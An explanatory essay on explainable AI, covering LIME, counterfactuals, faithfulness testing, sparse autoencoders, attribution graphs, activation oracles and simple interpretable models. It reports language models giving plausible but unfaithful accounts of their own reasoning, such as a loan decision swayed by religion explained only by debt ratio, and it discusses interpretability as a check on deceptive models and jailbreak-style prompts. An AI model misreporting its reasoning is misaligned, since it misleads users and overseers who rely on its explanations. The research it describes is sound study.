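# Explainable AI: the evidence of progress, and how to tell when an explanation system is too complex

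## What an explanation of an AI system is, and how one is tested

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. The field exists because nobody writes the rules that a modern model follows. Instead, a training procedure adjusts thousands, millions or billions of numbers until the model produces the right outputs, and people can't understand the model just by reading those numbers. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. The field is also called interpretability. Some researchers distinguish between the two terms but disagree on the difference, while Nauta and colleagues use them interchangeably.

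Many automatic systems, such as machines that sort letters by postal code, are used without explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) attribute this to low stakes or to long experience that the system works. They argue that explanations become necessary when the people who set the task could not write down everything they wanted from it. A bank, for example, would find it much harder to express fairness in a formula than to count defaults.

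### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose, then, that a bank scores loan applications with a neural network. The network takes in income, debts, years in the current job and postcode, and puts out a number between 0 and 1. The bank lends at 0.50 or above. An applicant who earns £31,000 and owes £9,000 gets 0.44, the bank turns her down, and she asks why. (The bank and its figures are invented.)

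The bank could give her a list of weighted inputs. From a starting value of 0.62, her income takes off 0.14 and her debt 0.09, while eleven years in the same job add 0.05. Researchers call this feature attribution, and a heat map over a photograph is the same thing with patches of the image in place of income and debt. A well-known way to produce such a list is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs each through the model, gives the copies closest to the original the most weight, and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. In symbols, the explanation of a case x is the formula g that minimises

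L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, πₓ measures closeness to x, L is the error g makes when it imitates f in that neighbourhood, and Ω is the complexity of g, for instance the number of inputs it uses. The penalty Ω is there because nobody can take in a list of several hundred weights. A shorter list is easier to read and usually a worse imitation.

The bank could instead give the applicant a rule: refuse anyone who earns less than £36,000 and owes more than £8,000. This rule is a surrogate model, a simpler model built to copy the decisions of the bank's model. Its fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree. At 95% fidelity, the rule gives one applicant in twenty a different decision from the bank's model. LIME's weighted sum is also a surrogate, but it only has to match the model near one application, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a good fit there does not imply a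 good fit to the model as a whole.

A counterfactual is shorter still: with £5,000 more income, she would have had the loan. Ideally, it gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced the other result, with everything else held constant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) also uses a refused loan as an example, in which the applicant earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help applicants understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, none of which requires looking inside the model. One refusal may have several true counterfactuals. Paying off £1,000 of debt might also have worked, and whoever chooses which counterfactual to send decides what the applicant learns.

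The remaining option does require looking inside the model. A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of small units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight set in training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative results into zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for this application. The bottom layer receives the form, the top layer produces the score, and nobody has assigned meanings to the activations in between. An engineer might report that one neuron in the second layer is strongly active for this applicant, that it is otherwise active mainly for people from a few postcodes, and that the score rises to 0.53 when she sets that neuron's activation to zero.

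*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) restricts a language model to two possible answers on a mortgage application, approve or deny, and measures the model's confidence as the gap between its internal scores for the two answers. A difference between Black and White applicants can appear in this gap even when the decisions match. Single neurons in large models are often hard to interpret, and many of the field's complex methods, such as sparse autoencoders and circuit diagrams, are attempts to find better units of description.

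The explanation system is the whole chain that produces what the applicant reads: the scoring model, the tool that probed it, perhaps a second model that labels or summarises the findings, and the final sentence or chart. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) object that researchers tend to evaluate such systems as a single block, and they call for tests of the separate parts as well as the whole.

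### Faithful and plausible

The engineer's report is hard to reconcile with the weighted list. If switching off a postcode neuron raises the score by 0.09, postcode mattered about as much as debt, but the list does not mention it. The list might have come from a method that attributes postcode's influence to income because the two are correlated in the bank's records. The applicant would have no reason to suspect this, since low income is the sort of reason she expects from a bank.

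*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's real basis. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because an unconvincing one would at least have made the judge cautious.

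In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, and had another language model write pairs of applications that differed in one trait. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved one application and rejected the other. Both times it gave a plausible explanation based on the debt-to-income ratio, which it treated as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and a tolerable one in the approval. It did not give religion as a reason in either explanation.

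One flipped pair could be an accident, but across all 2,500 applications the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. The effect is small, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written variants can differ in unintended ways. They also use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair. Still, it is hard to accept the debt-to-income ratio as the full explanation for those decisions. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on human ratings may reward explanations for sounding right rather than being right, which is a reason to expect more explanations like this from language models.

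An explanation can also look absurd and still be informative. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation showed that the classifier was bad despite its accuracy, because it relied on message headers.

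Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, because nobody has a readable copy of the model's true process to compare an explanation with. They delete the inputs that an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes, or they check whether two nearly identical cases with the same outcome get similar explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that such tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree from one task or model to the next. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation shorter than the model must lose something, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how much faithfulness is enough for a loan officer or a judge.

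### Prediction as a test

A more practical way to test whether someone understands a model is to ask them to predict its output. Simulatability is the degree to which a person who has the explanation can do this. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the test in two forms. In forward simulation, participants study some explained cases and then predict the model's output on new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see one case with its output and explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that case. For example, our loan applicant might be asked what the bank would decide at £34,000 and a different postcode.

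The altered version is the harder test for an unfaithful explanation. A reader who believes that only income and debt count will predict most ordinary decisions correctly, because income and postcode are correlated in the bank's records. Her predictions start to fail when the income is raised and the postcode stays the same. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) evaluates an explanation on such altered inputs by whether it lets the reader infer the model's answer on many of them and whether those inferences are correct.

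People can often guess what a model will do without help, so their accuracy alone is weak evidence that an explanation helped. It has to be compared with a baseline, which is their accuracy on the same task with no explanation or with a simpler method in its place. The gain over the baseline is called the uplift. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor first sees the original case, the model's answer and the altered case, and then the same material plus the explanation. Hase and Bansal kept the explained cases separate from the test cases, because a LIME explanation includes a predicted score that would reveal the model's answer. They also balanced right and wrong model outputs so that participants could not do well by guessing the true label.

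The participants were about thirty undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics. On a table of census records, where the model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, the participants' average accuracy without explanations was about 71%. LIME raised it by 11 percentage points, plus or minus about 9. On film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by 1 point, plus or minus nearly 10, which is no evidence of an effect.

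Since baselines differ, a gain in points can mislead. Going from 90% to 95% removes half of the remaining errors; going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the room that was left:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The test covered 18 language models that explained their own answers to yes-or-no questions on topics such as patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Five other language models served as the predictors. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation.

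By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that the two original models' explanations gave no uplift to any of five predictors. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones, apparently because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false. These results need not conflict with the earlier ones, because tabular questions with two possible answers are an easier setting than open-ended prompts. But together they show that uplift depends on the explanation, the task and the reader, so a figure for uplift is hard to interpret unless it specifies all three.

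### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests by how close they come to real use, and most later work has kept their scheme.

The test closest to actual use is what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. For the loan model, loan officers would review real files, some with explanations and some without, and the test would count how many wrong refusals each group caught. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives a medical example, in which doctors diagnose with and without the system's help. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with how much explanations written by people would help. A good result is strong evidence that the system is useful for that job, but it is expensive to get and may not carry over to another job. It also isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful to how the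 model works. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but it uses lay participants and simpler tasks, such as predicting a model's output or choosing the better of two explanations. These studies cost less, allow larger samples and let the experimenter control conditions such as the time available. They can show that people grasp one form of explanation more readily than another. They don't establish whether a loan officer would benefit, and Sokol and Vogt cite evidence that realistic tests can give very different results from simplified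 ones. The choice of what to measure also matters a great deal, because people can believe they understand a system after seeing an explanation when they do not. Hase and Bansal found no sign that participants' ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. A program computes a number that stands in for quality, such as the fidelity of the rule, its length, or the drop in the score after deleting the supposedly important inputs. This is fast and repeatable, which is partly why so few papers go on to test with users. It can expose an explanation that misdescribes the model, but it cannot show that anyone understands the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this kind of evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the type of explanation works.

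A test that uses a language model as the reader also belongs at this level, even though the task looks like one for people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model can do the task without using the explanation, in which case its accuracy is a poor guide to how much the explanation would help a person.

A user study is roughly the highest of these levels for testing whether an explanation is useful. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful, because a person who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A bank defending its explanations would therefore need at least two kinds of evidence, one for usefulness and one for faithfulness, and a strong result on one would not make up for a missing result on the other.

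Hase and Bansal also tested a composite of four kinds of explanation, reasonably expecting each to supply what the others lacked. Participants rated it among the best, but on the census records it raised their accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 11 for LIME, its simplest part, alone. With margins of about 10 points either way, the study is too small to prove that the composite was worse than LIME, but there is no sign that the extra parts improved accuracy. The same doubt applies to far larger explanation systems. To evaluate them, we need to decide what result, measured against which baseline, would count as progress, and find the point at which adding more parts stops contributing to it.

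## The case for building more elaborate tools

The people who build the most complex explanation systems argue that large networks are complicated and that their neurons rarely stand for anything a person would recognise, so researchers have to train a second model to find parts that do. The best-known advocates of this view are the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Chris Olah, one of its co-founders. They work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal steps by which a network turns an input into an output.

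### Why single neurons are hard to read

The work began with image models, in which some neurons were easy to interpret. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a neuron that detected cars. It took input from neurons that detected wheels and responded when the wheels were below the body of the car. Researchers can explain a neuron like this without a second model, by looking at the pictures that activate it and the weights that feed it.

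When Anthropic turned to language models, it found a few neurons as easy to interpret as the car detector, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they would undermine the engineer's report on our refused loan. Suppose the postcode neuron is also active for people who rent and for people who applied in December. Setting it to zero would remove all three signals, so the rise in the score would no longer be evidence about postcode in particular.

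Analyzing larger parts of a model doesn't solve the problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads, which move information from one word to another, are also polysemantic, and that some concepts may spread over several layers.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Take an invented network with two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and three concepts: cats, loans and rain. Two neurons define a flat plane, and each concept can have its own direction on that plane, 120 degrees from the others:

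cat = (1, 0)  loan = (−0.5, 0.87)  rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

All three concepts change the first neuron, so nobody could give it a single meaning. The directions are still distinct, so anyone who knew them could recognise a text about loans, at strength 2, from its activations (−1, 1.73). The arrangement works well as long as the concepts seldom occur together. According to Amodei, networks would do this because it lets them express more concepts than they have neurons, and so learn more. Some researchers think superposition is a misdiagnosis, as the next section explains. But much of the case for elaborate tools depends on it, because if concepts are directions that nobody knows, someone has to find them.

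### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that searches for those directions. Researchers first run the original model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. Each record is a list of numbers, x. The SAE's encoder turns x into a much longer list, f, whose entries are called features:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

W₁ and b₁ are weights that training adjusts, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

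x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features, so that the SAE uses few of them at a time. Researchers don't give the SAE a list of concepts, but they hope that the lowest-loss way to rebuild millions of activations from a few features each is to use the same concepts as the model.

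Suppose training has found the three directions in the toy network. The encoder compares the loan text's activations (−1, 1.73) with each direction and gets −1 for cat, 2 for loan and −1 for rain. ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder multiplies the loan direction by 2 and recovers the original activations exactly.

The penalty matters because other feature values would reconstruct the activations equally well. The three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts, so values of 1, 3 and 1 give the same result as loan alone at 2. With λ at 0.1, their loss is 0.5, against 0.2 for loan alone. The penalty also makes the SAE slightly understate the concept, since lowering loan from 2 to 1.95 adds a reconstruction error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005. The error is larger for a text about a cat and a loan, each at strength 1. The encoder gives each concept 0.5, so the decoder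 rebuilds an activation only half as long as the real one.

The penalty has the same role as Ω in LIME. However, LIME describes one decision using inputs that people already understand, whereas an SAE also has to learn the features it uses in its descriptions.

*Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2023, used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Anthropic later found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. According to Amodei, SAE features include concepts as specific as musical genres that express discontent. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of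 them.

Nobody can name 30 million features by hand, so Anthropic has another language model write the labels, typically from the texts that activate each feature most strongly. A label based on the strongest examples may not fit the others. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that human labels were generally more reliable than automated ones, though humans made mistakes too. In studying how a model adds numbers, the researchers took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could catch the error because they could check every two-digit sum, but few other subjects allow such a complete check.

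There is also no correct number of features. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve prompts that it completed with "during", and found no single feature that was active on all of them. The concept had split into narrower ones, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. A broad feature can also stop activating on cases that narrower features cover, so that it represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

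### From a list of concepts to a chain of steps

An SAE lists the concepts present at one point in a model. It doesn't explain how the concepts at one layer produce those at the next, because the neurons in between combine their inputs in a way that is hard to trace. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, using a few active features. Researchers can then trace those features instead of the neurons.

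Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Its loss has the same two parts as the SAE's:

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

Here y is the true output of a layer's neurons, ŷ is the prediction, a is a feature's activation, ‖W‖ is the size of its decoder weights, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off, so making a strongly active feature a little stronger barely increases the penalty. This weakens the toy example's incentive to understate activations.

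Replacing the neurons with the transcoder produces what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the test model, with an average of 88 features active per token, and about 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average of 235.

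A replacement that gives a different output from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because it is built to do so. They acknowledge that this match doesn't guarantee that the two models work in the same way.

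The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 give a strength of 0.6. A raw graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts and a researcher groups similar features by hand.

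In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas features to Texas features and on to Austin, alongside a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. To test the longer path in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the graph alone, because the swap changed the original model's answer as the graph predicted.

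### What the graphs leave out

The graphs are easier to read partly because they simplify the model. For one acronym prompt, a lightly pruned graph had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. Cross-layer features also shorten the chains. On an analogy between capitals and countries, a transcoder that worked one layer at a time produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. But the layer-by-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the shorter graph omits. If the original model also works that way, the shorter graph is less faithful to it.

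Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders with more features had lower reconstruction error and better automated interpretability scores. To test how faithfully the replacement model matched the original, they also disturbed both models and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers, and larger transcoders were somewhat less faithful.

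Copying the attention patterns leaves another gap, because the graph takes those patterns as given and can't explain them. After a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues call this a kind of regression, because older methods could explain it. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced another component to address this gap, a method that explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds the result to the graphs.

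Error nodes can also make up most of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues studied a garbled request for malware, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. An auditor would want an explanation for this kind of prompt, an unusual one written to get past a model's safeguards.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them insight they judged satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify. They describe their published examples as success cases that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When a graph works, they report that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments. Anthropic's *Tracing the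 thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Each graph explains the choice of one token. At an hour per graph, explaining every word in a 300-word answer would take one person nearly two months of full-time work. This workload shows why the builders want to automate the reading, and why a graph is a tool for researchers rather than an explanation a bank could send to an applicant.

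### Why not start with a guess?

More elaborate tools can help researchers find hypotheses to test. Lindsey and colleagues argue that this is often the hardest part, because training can produce mechanisms that nobody would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition through a Fourier transform, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools may be enough once there is a hypothesis. If researchers suspect that a model uses postcode, for example, they can test for that directly.

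Anthropic's examples support the case for more elaborate tools. Its researchers asked a model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, although the researchers had expected to show that it chose its rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

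Addition gave a similar result. For 36 + 59, one path in the model estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. This explanation was plausible, but the graph and the interventions indicated that it was unfaithful. Someone who tested only for the school method would have found that the model did something else, but would not have discovered the two paths.

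These are good reasons to have an exploratory tool, but weaker reasons to prefer this one, because Lindsey and colleagues did not write down their predictions in advance or run a blinded comparison with researchers who used simpler methods. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did better on all their metrics than raw neurons, even when they kept only the more active neurons, but they also say the same graph method can produce useful insights from neurons. According to Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools, researchers at other organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since worked with Anthropic's researchers to replicate and extend the graphs.

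### Tools that answer in words

By 2026, the difficulty of interpreting these outputs had become a reason to build more tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Newer systems train a language model to do some of the interpretation.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of a language model to answer ordinary questions about activations. A researcher runs the target model on some text and saves the activations from one layer. The researcher then gives the oracle a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive, along with one placeholder for each saved activation. Inside the oracle, the method adds each saved activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

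h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from different sources fit the same oracle. This discards v's original length.

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answered questions about hidden instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the saved activations. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on one high-end chip. Karvonen and colleagues report that their best oracles matched or beat the other tools that use a model's internals on all four of their main tests, which a later section examines.

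They also tested what each addition contributed. More varied training data usually helped, and the full mixture gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. They left out training on SAE features because its mixed results did not justify the added complexity, a kind of decision that few reports on elaborate tools include.

The oracle removes the need to read a graph, but its user has to trust another language model. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, and another team found about half of the free-text answers in safety tests too generic to check. An oracle may also fail to mention a concept that is present in an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates the concept's presence from the oracle's ability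 to put it into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried reading several layers at once and explored whether agreement among repeated answers could measure uncertainty.

Oracles have a deeper limit, which is that researchers can train them only where they already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the known answers with a reconstruction test. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a paragraph z. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the paragraph and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error

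‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. This is the SAE's idea with a paragraph of English in place of the list of features.

The two models can reduce that error without the paragraph being readable or true, and could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer when its use of language drifted too far. After training on the summaries alone, the system explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Full training raised this to between 60% and 80%. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

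The paragraphs also contain false statements. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the system might name a king the text never mentions, and to a reader this false detail would look just like the true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually stay close to the theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. The training method may explain why the errors stay close to the theme, since a wrong king from the right dynasty could still help the reconstructor get close to the activation.

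To check that the paragraphs were connected to the model's behaviour, the researchers returned to the rabbit couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They edited the paragraph to describe a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of those lines were odd.

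The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of Gurnee and colleagues (2026) belongs to a different family of tools, which translate activations into words from the model's vocabulary. The simplest of these, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to an activation from the middle of the network, skipping the layers in between. The J-lens accounts for those layers using a Jacobian, a table showing how much a small change in each input changes each output. This lets a researcher estimate which words an activation favours once the remaining layers have acted on it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as decoding "computational dispositions".

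The drawback is that this is a straight-line approximation. If raising an activation by 0.1 raises the score for "Austin" by 0.03, the slope predicts a gain of 0.6 for an increase of 2, but the network may respond quite differently to a change that large. Neuronpedia added a Jacobian lens in July 2026 and announced a "Better Jacobian Lens" in October. Researchers are also still developing the older tools. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new variant of the SAE.

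### How much the builders claim

Amodei argues for continuing on grounds of safety as well as science. If a model had learned to deceive people, its answers would be poor evidence of its intentions, so checking them independently would require examining the model's internals. He hopes for an "MRI for AI" that could find a wide range of problems, and in 2025 he bet strongly that the field would build one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also concedes that knowing every concept and circuit in a model would not by itself make it safer, and that a gap remains between the theory and practical value.

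Lindsey and colleagues, who built the graphs, call their method a stepping stone and expect something else to replace cross-layer transcoders. They also warn that the method would very likely miss an important problem in a safety audit, and that finding nothing wrong with a model should only slightly reduce suspicion that it is dangerous.

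## The case for simpler models and for reading neurons directly

SAEs, attribution graphs and activation oracles all leave the original model as it is and add another trained model to explain it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts, hospitals and banks should instead use models simple enough for people to read, so that nobody needs a separate explanation. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, also objects to the extra model, because he thinks people can already read most of the neurons in existing networks.

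### Models that people can read in full

Rudin's central argument is that an explanation of an unreadable model must sometimes be wrong. If the explanation matched the model in every case, the bank could make its decisions with the explanation alone. The surrogate rule for our refused loan misdescribes one decision in twenty, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg would measure how far an explanation departs from the model, but Rudin thinks the departure is a reason not to use an unreadable model at all when someone's liberty or health depends on it.

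Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin objects that their model assumed a straight-line effect of age, while COMPAS appears to use age in a more complicated way. Some of the effect they attributed to race may therefore be due to age, and nobody outside the company can check. A long questionnaire also leaves room for typing errors, which defendants are unlikely to catch if they can't recompute their scores.

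As an alternative, Rudin gives a complete model for predicting an arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS. A program called CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

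(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than one case in a hundred. This penalty limits the complexity of the model that makes the decision, so the explanation can't differ from the model. The similar penalties in LIME and the SAE limit only the complexity of a description. This doesn't make the list fair. It uses age and sex to predict that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested. He may well object to that, but he can see exactly how the prediction was made.

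Many researchers expect simple models to be less accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman took this view in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), where he graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine many trees, F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, debt or prior offences. She relies partly on Breiman's observation in the same paper that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that one is simple. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, and Rudin accepts that the search can take a lot of computing and expert time.

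One medical case supports both sides. In the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Their neural network scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simple weighted sum scored 0.77. They still chose the weighted sum for use with patients, because a readable set of rules learned from the same records included one that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, and the researchers couldn't tell what similar patterns the network had learned. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem with a better simple model, which adds up one curve for each input and a few curves for pairs of inputs. It was about as accurate as the less readable methods they compared it with, and it showed the asthma effect clearly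 enough for an expert to remove it. The first simple model seems to have scored lower largely because it was so crude.

Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should deploy an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Our bank's application form has a handful of meaningful columns, so the bank would have to show that a readable model leads to worse loans before deploying an unreadable one. A language model is a much harder case, because no single word in a prompt has a fixed effect on the answer, and nobody has written a list of rules that can translate a letter or fix a program.

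### Language models with most of the connections removed

OpenAI tried to apply the idea to language models in November 2025. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron that might combine 2,000 inputs in an ordinary model would combine about two in one of these, few enough for a person to follow.

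The researchers then took 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a piece of text in a program. For each task they removed as many parts of the model as they could while it still performed well, and called the remainder the circuit. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code in general.

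In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model chooses the matching mark. The model could still do the task with everything else removed, but it failed without these few connections.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. To work out how deeply a list is nested, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did. An unfaithful explanation tends to fail on altered cases like this, so the successful prediction is better evidence for their explanation than the circuit's small size.

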